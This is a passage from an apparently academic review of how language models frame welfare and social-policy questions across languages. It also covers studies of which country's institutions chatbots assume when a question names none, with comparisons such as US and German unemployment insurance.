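Two answers can take the same stance, for or against a proposal, but frame it very differently. For example, both might oppose the German proposal to withdraw the citizen's allowance from people who refuse jobs. The first says that government should protect the poor and that conservatives exaggerate welfare dependency, an argument that could have come from an American newspaper. The second says that the constitution guarantees everyone a dignified minimum, and that this is why the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the heaviest existing benefit cuts in 2019. Both count as "no" in the Wahl-O-Mat, but only the second makes an argument that a German reader would recognise as central to the dispute.

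Questionnaires also hide framing import because they supply the frame themselves. Swedish editors wrote the Swedish propositions, so each one already names a Swedish institution and a choice that Swedish parties dispute. A model that only has to agree or disagree doesn't need to select the problem or the opposing sides. Chen and colleagues went further and removed the introductions and reasons from the motions so that persuasive language would not influence the votes. That is sensible for measuring a stance, but it deletes the text in which a party presents the problem and its cause.

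Translation can also remove the frame. The Swedish proposition about immigrants refers to *svensk välfärd*, meaning welfare in the broad Swedish sense. In Bruinsma and colleagues' English list, this becomes "Swedish welfare benefits", which suggests cash. The models received the Swedish wording, so the scores are unaffected, but English-speaking readers may think the result is about a narrower policy.

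*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) comes closer to the parties' own language by measuring how well models predict the text of manifestos and speeches, rather than asking them questions. Across ten languages, most of the ten models predicted social-democratic manifestos best, and all of them predicted nationalist manifestos worst. The pattern was much the same before and after post-training, so it probably comes from pretraining. Barmettler thinks post-training is the more likely source of models' shared opinions. Both could be right, because familiarity with a party's language is different from agreement with the party. Familiarity may matter more than agreement for framing, since a model that predicts a party's phrases poorly may also be worse at putting that party's case in the party's own words. Lerner and Yvon did not test this, and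 they did not separate passages on welfare from the rest.

The Swedish texts would allow a more direct test, because a reader could record the problem, cause and remedy each one presents. Bruinsma and colleagues define framing in almost these terms, and they note that a text in favour of tougher sentences might stress victims, public order or inequality. But their grades cover only the direction and strength of each text, so an essay for a higher child allowance gets the same grade whether it argues from child poverty or from the equal treatment of all families.

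## What changes when the same question is asked in another language

Bruinsma and colleagues tested models in Swedish, and *IssueBench* tested them in English. Comparing the two results assumes that changing the language does not change a model's stance. This is an assumption of *measurement invariance*, the property that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way across languages or groups.

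Let *θ* stand for a respondent's attitude to redistribution and *x* for an answer to a questionnaire item. The item is invariant between English and French if, for every value of *θ*,

P(*x* | *θ*, English) = P(*x* | *θ*, French).

A survey item works the same way in two languages if people with the same attitude have the same chance of agreeing with it in either one. Otherwise, a gap between English and French answers may come from attitudes, the item or both, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

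### A welfare item with no exact translation

Suppose a researcher wants to translate the statement "The government spends too much on welfare" into French. *Aides sociales* is the everyday term for benefits, but it can include family and housing allowances that go to many working households. *Assistanat* has the disapproving tone of "welfare" in American English, but it means dependency on benefits, so the statement would no longer be about a programme. *État-providence* means the whole welfare state, including pensions and hospitals. A French person who wants generous pensions and strict rules for the unemployed could agree with one version and reject another.

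Asking the same question in another language could change a model's answer substantially. Even within English, Americans answered very differently when asked about "welfare" than when asked about "assistance to the poor".

A further difficulty is that a language model whose answers change with the wording may have no fixed attitude *θ* for a bad translation to distort. It is more practical to ask whether an audit in another language would produce the same conclusions.

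### Eighteen economic items in three languages

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, using the official version in each language. They submitted each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and repeated the whole test four times. Eighteen of the 62 items count towards the economic score. Each answer, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", has a weight. The score is the sum of the weights divided by 8, plus 0.38, with negative scores on the left.

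| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models scored left of zero in English, Spanish and French, but their order changed with the language. Four of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and Spanish, all because Mistral Large went from the least left-wing model in English to the most left-wing in Spanish. Four pairs changed order between English and French. The paper's summary figure of four to five reversals also covers the quiz's social axis, where five pairs changed order between English and French.

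The models' order reverses easily because their scores are close together. In English, the models differed from one another by an average of 0.58 points on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. Three of the five models moved by less than 0.1 points between English and Spanish.

To test whether the official translations caused the pattern, Levy Yeyati and colleagues retranslated the English original into Spanish and French with the translation program DeepL. The pattern largely held, and the old and new economic shifts correlated at 0.94 or above. Five pairs now changed order in Spanish and four in French, but only three in each language did so under both translations. Mistral's shift to the left in Spanish shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points and became sensitive to which items the researchers counted.

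Rewording the quiz within each language, by translating it into German and back, also changed the results. In English alone, it moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, more than most of the differences between languages. GPT-3.5's two-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared with the reworded quiz. The economic result that held up best was that GPT-5.2 scored further left in French than in English, by 1.7 points with the official wording, 1.6 with DeepL's translation and 3.1 with the reworded versions.

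Even that result shows only a difference in general economic lean. The economic items include one on whether the rich pay too much tax and another on whether globalisation should serve humanity rather than transnational corporations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not score redistribution separately, and a shift on the economic axis could come entirely from items on trade and business.

### A neutral point built from a model's own arguments

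Fixed questionnaires build in their designers' definition of left and right. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tried to avoid this by measuring each model against arguments it had written itself. They tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 topics, which produced about 74,000 passages.

The basic unit, a cell, is one model writing in one language on one topic. For each cell, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. A request might ask for a news article about healthcare access, focusing on cost and supporting medical services. The neutral version replaces "supporting" with a word such as "concerning".

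Three other models then turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content. From the 20 argued passages in the cell, a simple statistical classifier learned which direction in those numbers separates the case for from the case against. It gave each neutral passage a score

*s* = 2σ(**x** · **β**) − 1,

where **x** is the passage's list of numbers, **β** is the learned direction, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score near +1 means that the neutral passage resembles the model's case for the position, and a score near −1 means that it resembles the case against. The researchers put the results from the three sets of numbers on a common scale and averaged them over the ten passages. The result is the cell's *neutral point*.

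This method doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as the political centre in Greece or Thailand, but its scale changes with the language. If a model writes a weaker case against public transport in Chinese than in Portuguese, its neutral point may move even though its neutral passages are equivalent. The method can also miss a change in framing. A model could discuss health care in terms of insurance premiums in one language and waiting lists in another, yet have the same neutral point in both.

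The scores agree only moderately with human judgement. Three people rated passages in four languages, and their ratings of single passages correlated with the scores at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. Agreement on topic averages was better, at 0.51 to 0.77.

Amayuelas and colleagues then divided the variation in scores among its possible sources. "Systematic" variation is what remains after excluding differences among the ten neutral passages in the same cell.

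| Source of variation | Share of all variation (%) | Share of systematic variation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, across all topics | 1.0 | 8 |
| Language, depending on the topic | 6.4 | 54 |
| Topic | 3.1 | 26 |
| Everything involving the model | 1.4 | 12 |
| Differences within cells | 88.0 | – |

Language accounts for 62 per cent of the systematic variation, about five times the model's share, but only about 7 per cent of all the variation. Most of the variation, 88 per cent, lay among the ten neutral passages in each cell, which came from ten different prompts. This variation hardly changed when the researchers regenerated five models' neutral passages with the randomness turned off, so it came from the wording of the prompts rather than chance. For someone who asks an assistant one question, the phrasing will usually matter more than the language.

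Most of the language effect depends on the topic, so no language shifts models' answers in the same direction on every topic. A user cannot correct for the effect by assuming, for example, that answers in Arabic lean conservative.

The 11 models largely shared the pattern. On average, each model's results had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten. This agreement could come from the languages themselves, from text that all developers train on, or from the translations used in the test. Every model received the same phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated once for each language. If the Thai phrase for "medical services" happened to sound warmer than the English one, all 11 models would probably shift together.

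The researchers checked in two ways whether wording could explain the effect of language. Swapping one neutral word for another, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. An automated audit found no serious problems in the translated topic names or position phrases. The audit is the more relevant check because most of the language effect varies by topic, while the neutral words are the same for every topic. Slanted translations of a topic's own phrases would produce this variation, and only an independent set of translations could rule them out.

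The study's 14 topics do not include welfare, taxation, pensions or inequality. The closest is health care. The neutral point in English was 0.70 below the average of the 16 languages, towards the case against "medical services", while the next lowest, Thai, was only 0.21 below. American arguments about cost and insurance could explain this, as could British arguments about waiting lists, but the study did not examine which arguments appeared. The position is also odd because hardly anyone opposes medical services, and debates in welfare states are about who should pay for them.

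### Few differences or many

*Clash of Languages* suggests that language matters more than the choice of model, but Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) found almost the opposite in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*. They used the same 239 statements from voting advice applications as Ceron and colleagues, but asked about them in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. Of 15 models, they analysed only the six whose answers stayed reasonably consistent when the wording changed.

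Language had no significant effect on the models' overall stance, though the models differed clearly from one another. Three models, Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5, did show significant differences between languages, but only on the welfare state and environmental protection. Thirty-eight of the statements concerned expanding the welfare state.

Weeber and colleagues then asked whether political training in English would carry over to other languages. They trained two small models on sentences from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version and right-wing answers in another. On most issues, the models moved in the intended direction in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was again on the welfare state, in the right-wing version of Llama 3.1.

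This experiment suggests that models may import framing from one language into another, since preferences that raters express in English could affect what the model writes in German. However, it measured agreement with statements and did not examine whether the English manifestos' vocabulary or arguments also carried over.

Other researchers have found larger differences. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven downloadable models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions. On the economic axis, the number of language pairs that differed significantly, out of 91, rose with model size, from 13 to 33 in the Qwen-3 family and from 36 to 44 in Aya Expanse. Answers in Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian often departed from the left-libertarian position that larger models took in most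 languages.

Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages and also told them to answer as people of different nationalities. As Levy Yeyati and colleagues report, changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality. Durmus and colleagues had found that naming a nationality had much more effect than translating the question. These findings can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Helwe and colleagues measured how far the answers moved in any direction, while Durmus and colleagues measured whether they moved towards the opinions of people in the country concerned. A clumsy translation could shift a model's score a long way without bringing its answers closer to Turkish or Brazilian opinion, for example.

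Studies also disagree on whether models' answers lean further left or right in English than in other languages. Gurgurov and colleagues found that answers in English were among the most left-libertarian, particularly in larger models. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, a 2026 study by Nadeem and colleagues found that answers in English were slightly more conservative on the economic axis than those in other European languages.

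### Writing about China and the United States

The clearest case of language changing a model's political stance has little to do with welfare. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and other texts in English and Chinese about 60 issues. They took the 30 issues about China from American news and the 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each text as for the issue, against it or neutral.

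Prompts in Chinese produced more favourable writing about China from all four models. The share of DeepSeek's texts on Chinese issues that were entirely positive rose from 11 per cent in English to 30 per cent in Chinese, and Llama's rose from 7 to 17 per cent. Chinese models were also more critical of the United States, and less critical of China, than American models were.

To compare the two influences, Lim and Röttger used a measure that is 0 when two sets of texts have the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes diverge. None of the 60 issues is a welfare programme. The closest ones follow, with the average and the most language-dependent issue for comparison.

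| Issue | Effect of language | Effect of model's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 60 issues | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| US economic policy | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| US approach to inflation | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| China's policies on its declining population | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| China's 2024 economic stimulus | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.348 | 0.104 |

Language has less effect on answers about each of the four economic issues than it does on average across all issues. If welfare resembles these four, the large shifts on foreign policy are a poor guide to how much answers about pensions would change. Four issues are too few to establish this, and models may write balanced answers about a broad subject such as "US economic policy" in any language.

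The largest effect may also be partly due to translation. In English, "influence campaign" suggests covert manipulation. The Chinese wording is closer to "movement for external influence", which can sound harmless or even admirable, so the models may have been writing about somewhat different subjects in the two languages.

### Why the findings differ

The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement, if models respond similarly in Western European languages and differently in more distant ones. Weeber and colleagues found almost no differences across five Western European languages, while the outliers in Gurgurov and colleagues' study included Turkish and Persian. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues found differences using only English, Spanish and French, all of which Weeber's team also tested.

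The choice of test seems to matter more. Both of those studies included GPT-3.5. Its economic score on the Political Compass was almost five points further right in French than in English, but its overall stance showed no comparable shift on the voting advice statements. This may be because the tests score answers differently. The Political Compass distinguishes "agree" from "strongly agree", while Weeber's team recorded only agreement or disagreement. A model that agrees mildly in English and strongly in French would get different scores on the Political Compass but the same result in the other study. Researchers could easily check this by rescoring the Political Compass answers as plain agreement or disagreement.

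Translation probably explains some individual results but not the whole pattern, because most of the compass differences remained with new DeepL translations. Translation is a more serious concern for *Clash of Languages*, which used only one set of translations.

Larger models had more pairs of languages whose answers differed significantly, but the differences were not necessarily larger. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the larger Aya model's answers as forming a tight cluster in nearly all languages, even though 44 of the 91 pairs differed significantly on economics. A statistical test can detect a small gap when a model answers very consistently, and it may miss larger gaps in smaller models because their answers are noisier.

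A model with a weak command of a language can also look politically moderate. Llama 3.1 70B was among the most centrist models in Turkish and Slovenian, neither of which is among the eight languages it officially supports. Partly random answers produce a score near the middle, so such a score doesn't show that the model has adapted to Turkish politics.

### One language, many welfare states

Spanish-speaking countries have very different policy traditions, so if a model favours redistribution more in Spanish than in English, that does not necessarily mean it has adopted their outlook. No single position on benefits is moderate in Mexico, Spain and Argentina. Mexico pays a universal pension to people aged 65 and over. Spain relies mainly on contributory pensions and added a national means-tested minimum income in 2020. Argentina's "universal" child allowance is mainly for the children of parents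 who are unemployed or work informally.

People who share a language may live under different welfare systems. French is spoken in France, Quebec and Senegal, and Arabic is spoken in Egypt, where bread subsidies are a central welfare issue, and in Kuwait, which has no personal income tax. English is spoken in Britain, which has the National Health Service, and in the United States, where many people get health insurance through an employer. The language of a prompt is therefore at most a clue to where the user lives, and a score for each language averages over places where the welfare debates differ.

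Amayuelas and colleagues looked for a link to national values. They averaged World Values Survey answers from 66 countries for each language and compared the averages with the neutral points on 11 topics, but found no significant correlations. With only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a real link, and averaging countries that share a language would have blurred any national differences. Their maps give every country with the same main language the same value, so Mexico and Spain look identical.

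Separating the effects of language and country requires holding one constant. Levy Yeyati and colleagues came close to this by having models answer in all three languages as supporters of five Argentine political camps. The answers still differed between languages, including some from Qwen-2.5, which had shown no differences without an assigned identity. Because every camp was Argentine, a change of country cannot easily explain these differences. However, the labels may not have meant the same thing in each language. In Argentina, a *radical* supports the Radical Civic Union, a long-established party near the centre, but the word suggests an extremist to most English readers.

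Switzerland would offer a cleaner comparison. Its voters decided on a thirteenth monthly pension payment using official texts in German, French and Italian. If a model's answers about that proposal differed across the three languages, the cause would have to be the language or the wording, since the pension, the parties and the country are the same. The reverse test would keep the question in Spanish and change only the country it names.

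A model that takes the same stance in German as in English may still be importing an American framing, because its German answer may be a translated American argument. A study that records only whether the model agrees or disagrees cannot detect this.

Even a study of open-ended writing can apply one country's political divisions to another. When Weeber and colleagues asked their models for short opinionated texts, one of the welfare topics was "universal programs vs. targeted assistance", with universal programs assigned to the left and targeted assistance to the right. That division is familiar in the United States, but in Sweden a conservative could defend the universal child allowance, and the text would still count as left-wing on this measure.

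## Which country's institutions an assistant assumes

Someone who asks how long unemployment benefit lasts may not think to say which country they live in. The assistant must then infer the country, ask for it or assume a default. Models appear to rely heavily on the language of the question, which is a poor guide to the user's country.

### Sixty questions that name no country

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tests which country's institutions models assume, using 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "The public pension system for retirees". Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions. About a dozen prompts concern taxes, benefits or pensions, and the others range from food safety to judicial independence.

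Four models from US developers and three from Chinese developers answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions: no system prompt, a system prompt asking a "helpful assistant" to be direct and concise, and one requiring a single best response. This produced 2,520 answers. An annotator labelled each answer by the country whose rules or institutions it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it. Answers that compared several countries, or named none, got separate labels. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83 per cent of them.

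The table gives the percentage of answers with each label in two of the three conditions.

| System prompt | Developers | Prompt language | US | China | Other single jurisdiction | Several | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
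| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Single answer | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Single answer | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Single answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Single answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of all English answers used a US framework and 53.3 per cent of Chinese answers used a Chinese one. Without a system prompt, most English answers compared countries or stayed general, and US-developed models used a US framework in 29.2 per cent of cases. The 74.5 per cent figure reflects an unusual instruction, so it does not measure the share of ordinary answers that are American. It still suggests that a company that tells its assistant to be brief and decisive may get more answers that assume one country's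 framework without saying so.

All seven models moved in the same direction when the language changed. Under the single-answer instruction, Chinese-developed models gave American answers to English prompts more often than US-developed models did. A user in Europe therefore can't avoid an American default just by choosing a model from a company outside the United States.

The wording of the prompts may have pushed the models slightly toward assuming American institutions in English and mainland Chinese ones in Chinese. The English versions use the American spellings "labor" and "defense", and one asks about "labor unions", which people in Britain call trade unions. The Chinese versions are in simplified characters, which mainland China uses but Taiwan and Hong Kong do not, and one contains the official name of a Chinese appeal procedure. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they measured the combined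 effect of language and wording. They do not report results for the welfare prompts separately, although the pattern held whichever group of topics they left out.

The harm a default does depends on who is asking. Suppose 40 out of every 100 people asking such a question in English need American rules. An assistant that gives an American answer 75 per cent of the time, whoever is asking, would give 45 people rules that do not apply to them. At 30 per cent, close to the rate for US-developed models without a system prompt, the number would be 18. A Chinese default is a better guess for a question in simplified Chinese, since most people who write it live in mainland China, but it would give the wrong rules to a Chinese-speaking immigrant who needs to understand the Canadian tax system.

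### Unemployment insurance for a user in Germany

One of the 60 prompts reads "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". In Wang and Suresh's example, a user in Germany receives an answer about American rules without warning. Both countries have social insurance against unemployment, so the answer would look relevant, but it would be wrong on nearly every point that matters to the user.

| | United States | Germany |
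|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Each state, within federal rules | A national agency |
| Who pays | Almost entirely employers | Employers and employees, half each |
| Usual benefit | Roughly half of earlier pay, up to a state limit | 60 per cent of earlier net pay, 67 per cent for parents |
| Longest normal duration | 26 weeks in most states, less in some | 12 months for most workers, up to 24 for older ones |
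| Leaving a job without good reason | Usually no benefit | Usually a 12-week suspension |

The user might conclude that the money will run out after six months, or that applying after resigning is pointless. The answer would also leave out a German rule that has no close American equivalent. Workers must register as job-seekers three months before their job ends or, if they have less notice, within three days of learning that it will end. Those who register late can lose a week's benefit.

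An assistant that asked "Which country's rules do you need?" could avoid all of these errors if it knew the German rules. A statement of scope, such as "This describes the United States", would warn the user that the answer doesn't apply, but wouldn't tell them how long the German benefit lasts or when to register.

In some countries the premise of the prompt is false. Australia has no unemployment insurance, since its JobSeeker Payment is a means-tested benefit funded by general taxation. Nigeria has no national scheme either, although workers who have been without a job for four months may withdraw up to a quarter of their pension savings. A good answer for these users would correct the premise, but one based on American institutions would confirm it.

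### A US-bias criterion for real questions

Most people don't talk to an assistant in short noun phrases such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots, on subjects including money, health, law and religion. They tested, among other things, whether an answer was free of US bias.

The judge model first checks whether the question names a country or implies one with a term such as "NHS" or "Universal Credit". If the question does neither, the judge checks the answer for signs of an American default, such as naming the Internal Revenue Service as the tax authority, presenting dollar limits as universal, or treating American employment law as standard. The answer fails if it contains such a sign without clearly stating that the information is American. For example, one user asked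 whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the answer listed American federal, state and county agencies without saying they were American.

The researchers separated factual questions from analytical ones, which call for advice, comparison or judgement. The table shows the percentage of answers that failed.

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
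|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | – | 10.2 | – |

These rates probably understate the problem for questions about benefits and taxes. Many of the questions, such as one asking for foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so a model has little chance to fail. Economic and financial questions were 29 per cent of the set, but Ceron and colleagues do not report US bias for them separately.

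Web search gives a model access to local sources, but it roughly doubled Claude's failure rate and also raised GPT-5.4's, while lowering Gemini's. The increases may have occurred because searches in English return mostly American pages, or because models with search results name more agencies and amounts. The study did not test either explanation.

The criterion is also hard to apply. Two researchers who labelled a sample of answers agreed only weakly on US bias, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Discussing their differences raised this to 0.40, still the lowest of the criteria they compared. The judge model matched the final human labels on 83 per cent of just 31 examples. That error rate, about one in six, is larger than most of the failure rates in the table, so small differences between models mean little.

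The test detects only American defaults. An answer would pass even if it referred an Australian to Britain's tax office without stating that assumption, so the results cannot show whether models also have a British default.

### When the user names the place

If a prompt names the country, the model doesn't have to assume one, but it must still get that country's rules right. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) examined whether models do this equally well everywhere. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and rewrote them so that nothing tied them to one country. They then told three models that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for an answer, the relevant legal provision and a summary of it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions.

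The summary or the reference was wrong in 45 per cent of cases for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. These figures include small slips, such as citing the neighbouring subsection, and the rates of serious error were 24, 37 and 46 per cent. The models were current in late 2024 and are now several generations old, so the differences between cities are more informative than the error rates themselves.

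These errors differ from defaulting to another country's laws. For London and Sydney, the models most often cited British and Australian laws, so they generally used the location they were given but were less accurate about what its laws said.

The gap also depended on the subject. For employment, the closest of the four subjects to social insurance, the error rates were 43 per cent for Los Angeles, 48 for London and 41 for Sydney. Sydney's error rate for housing was much higher, at 79 per cent. Australian employment law is largely national, whereas tenancy law belongs to the states, and the models never summarised the New South Wales tenancy act correctly in 32 attempts. Models may therefore be more likely to make errors about benefits with regional rules than about national ones.

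Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn more about the law of large jurisdictions because more people write about it. Population cannot be the whole explanation, since England and Wales have far more people than California. Another possible reason is that Californian law is more concentrated, which fits their finding that the answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London. The Reddit forum is also mostly American, and the problems people describe there may suit American law even without the place names.

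Newer models do better on some tests. In *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered at least 98 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly when the question named China, California or Germany. The questions covered labour law but not benefits. The researchers also kept only questions on which three other models agreed, which made the test easier than a random selection.

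*Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested 24 models on British public health guidance. The best models scored over 90 per cent on multiple-choice questions but did less well when they had to answer in their own words.

Models also make mistakes about American programmes. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* asked about SNAP, the means-tested programme that helps Americans buy food, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, was correct 71.7 per cent of the time. Vals AI has since retired the test, saying that performance had saturated. An inaccurate answer about a British benefit is therefore not in itself evidence of American bias, since the model may not know the rule.

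### English speakers outside the United States

People who write in English but live outside the US should be most at risk of an assistant assuming American institutions without saying so, but there is little evidence on them. Wang and Suresh mention a report in a Canadian business magazine about accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a warning in a guide to British employment disputes that chatbots apply foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines. These reports establish that the error happens, but not how often.

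In the audit, US-developed models that had to give a single answer in English used a jurisdiction other than the United States or China in 21.2 per cent of their answers. The published results do not break down this category, which includes Britain, India and the European Union, so they do not show whether there is a British default alongside the American one. Models probably had good reason to choose another country in some of these answers, since one prompt concerns value-added tax, which the United States does not have.

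The largest dedicated test, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), is British. Its 22,066 questions and answers are based on the British government's website and cover benefits, taxes and other services. A model generated the questions in the style of posts on public forums. The 11 models tested seldom declined to answer, wrote at length and varied widely in accuracy. But the benchmark measures whether statements agree with the official guidance, so an American rule and an outdated British one both count as errors. Anyone with the models' answers could sort the errors by country of origin, which would directly measure which country's institutions the models assume.

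Welfare rules also differ within the United Kingdom. Scotland has replaced several disability benefits with its own and pays a Scottish Child Payment, which England does not have. The benchmark assigns each question to an imaginary person in England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, so it could also show whether models apply English rules across the UK.

None of these studies tested users in India or Nigeria, and the only Australian evidence is the Sydney part of *Place Matters*. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) discuss all three countries as places where schools, courts and governments inherited British conventions, but they tested only American and British English. Asking for British English reduced the models' American default but did not remove it. On one set of encyclopaedic questions, the share of GPT-4o's answers that read as American fell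 from 79 to 45 per cent. These figures measure spelling, vocabulary and phrasing, so an answer with British spelling could still describe American benefits.

### Institutions and reasons

These audits mainly cover the institutions in an answer and provide very little evidence about its arguments. Wang and Suresh prompted models to describe a system, which gave the models hardly any reason to set out opposing sides. Their labels also could not record imported arguments. An answer that named no country would count as generic even if it presented unemployment benefits as a contest between big government and individual responsibility. The WildSEEK criterion mentions American "framing" and "norms", but the warning signs it lists are agencies, dollar amounts, licences and laws.

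Suppose a user asks whether Germany should keep paying unemployment insurance to older workers for longer than to younger ones. Because the question names the country, a model may correctly report the 24-month limit. In the German debate, supporters say people who have paid in for decades have earned longer protection, and critics say long payments become a route to early retirement. An answer that gave the correct limit but replaced these arguments with a dispute over the size of government would still pass every test described here.

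A model can also assume American institutions without using American arguments. For example, it might describe American unemployment insurance to a German user but discuss it in terms of what contributors have earned, which most Germans would find familiar. Frequent references to American institutions are therefore a reason to look for American arguments, but they do not show that the model uses them.

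### Where the default might come from

The most common explanation is that models link phrases such as "income tax" to American agencies because so much English text on the web is American. Text in Chinese is more likely to be about China. This would also explain why English answers are less tied to one country, since people write in English about many countries.

Nayeem and Rafiei provide some indirect support. Across six large collections of training text, American spellings made up 73 to 87 per cent of the cases in which British and American spellings differ. But spelling is a rough guide to where a text comes from or which country it discusses, because people in many countries write American English, and an American can write about the German pension system.

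Human feedback is another possible cause, since American annotators may prefer answers about institutions they recognise. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms were also more common than British ones in all 21 post-training datasets they examined. In each of five model families, the finished assistant favoured American forms more strongly than the version before post-training did. The researchers caution that this comparison does not prove post-training was the cause, and it too concerns only wording. To test the explanation for institutions, someone would have to give Wang and Suresh's prompts to the same model before and after post-training.

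The third possibility is hidden localisation. A company that offers a model over the internet may add instructions that outsiders can't see, including some that depend on language. Wang and Suresh could not rule this out for the four models they used over the internet. However, they found the same pattern in the other three, Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models, which they ran on their own computers, where no company could add instructions. Hidden instructions may strengthen the default in some products, but they cannot be the only cause.

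### Asking, stating the scope or fixing the country

Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant use the country the user has named, or ask for one if none is named and the question depends on local rules. If it has to answer before it knows the country, it should briefly describe how several countries differ. If it chooses one country, it should name that country at the start. They did not test these recommendations with users. Their labels have no category for answers that ask where the user is, so the audit does not show how often models already do this.

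Each remedy has a drawback. Frequent questions are tiresome, and newcomers who do not know the local terms may struggle to answer them. Stating the scope is quick, but it can improve a model's score more than its usefulness. Under the WildSEEK criterion, an answer that assumes American institutions passes if it is clearly labelled as American, even if the user lives in Kenya.

A comparison of countries helps only if the model doesn't mix up their rules. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking models to match legal conclusions to China, California and Germany. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all three correctly in 86.9 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.6 did so in only 43.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.5 per cent. Some of these errors may reflect difficulty with the task's format. GPT-5.6 matched each country correctly only about half the time, so when it failed, it usually got all three wrong.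 If it had only confused two countries, it would have matched the third correctly.

The most reliable remedy may be to set the country in advance. The British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions only about British services, so it doesn't have to guess which country a question is about. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public trials, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The Open Data Institute, which helped develop the CitizenQuery benchmark, similarly advises keeping answers close to official sources. General assistants could let users save a country in their settings.

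A saved country of residence would still be wrong for some questions. A retired Briton living in Spain may want to know about the British pension she paid into or about Spanish income tax, and her location doesn't reveal which. The answer depends on which country's rules apply, so asking "Which country's pension do you mean?" is better than asking "Where do you live?"

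## How models divide social budgets and aid

Questionnaires cover each policy separately, so a model can support both higher pensions and lower taxes. Some researchers have instead given models a fixed sum to divide, either between public programmes or between people who need help. Giving more to one programme or person leaves less for the others, so the answers show a model's priorities. They show less about framing, because most of these studies focus on the amounts rather than the models' reasons.

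### Two national budgets

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The prompt gave the budget, $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany, and described each country's main problems. It listed 72 items in twelve areas, such as health, pensions, housing, justice and migration, and required a percentage, an amount and a short justification for each. Each model answered six times per country, which produced 48 budgets.

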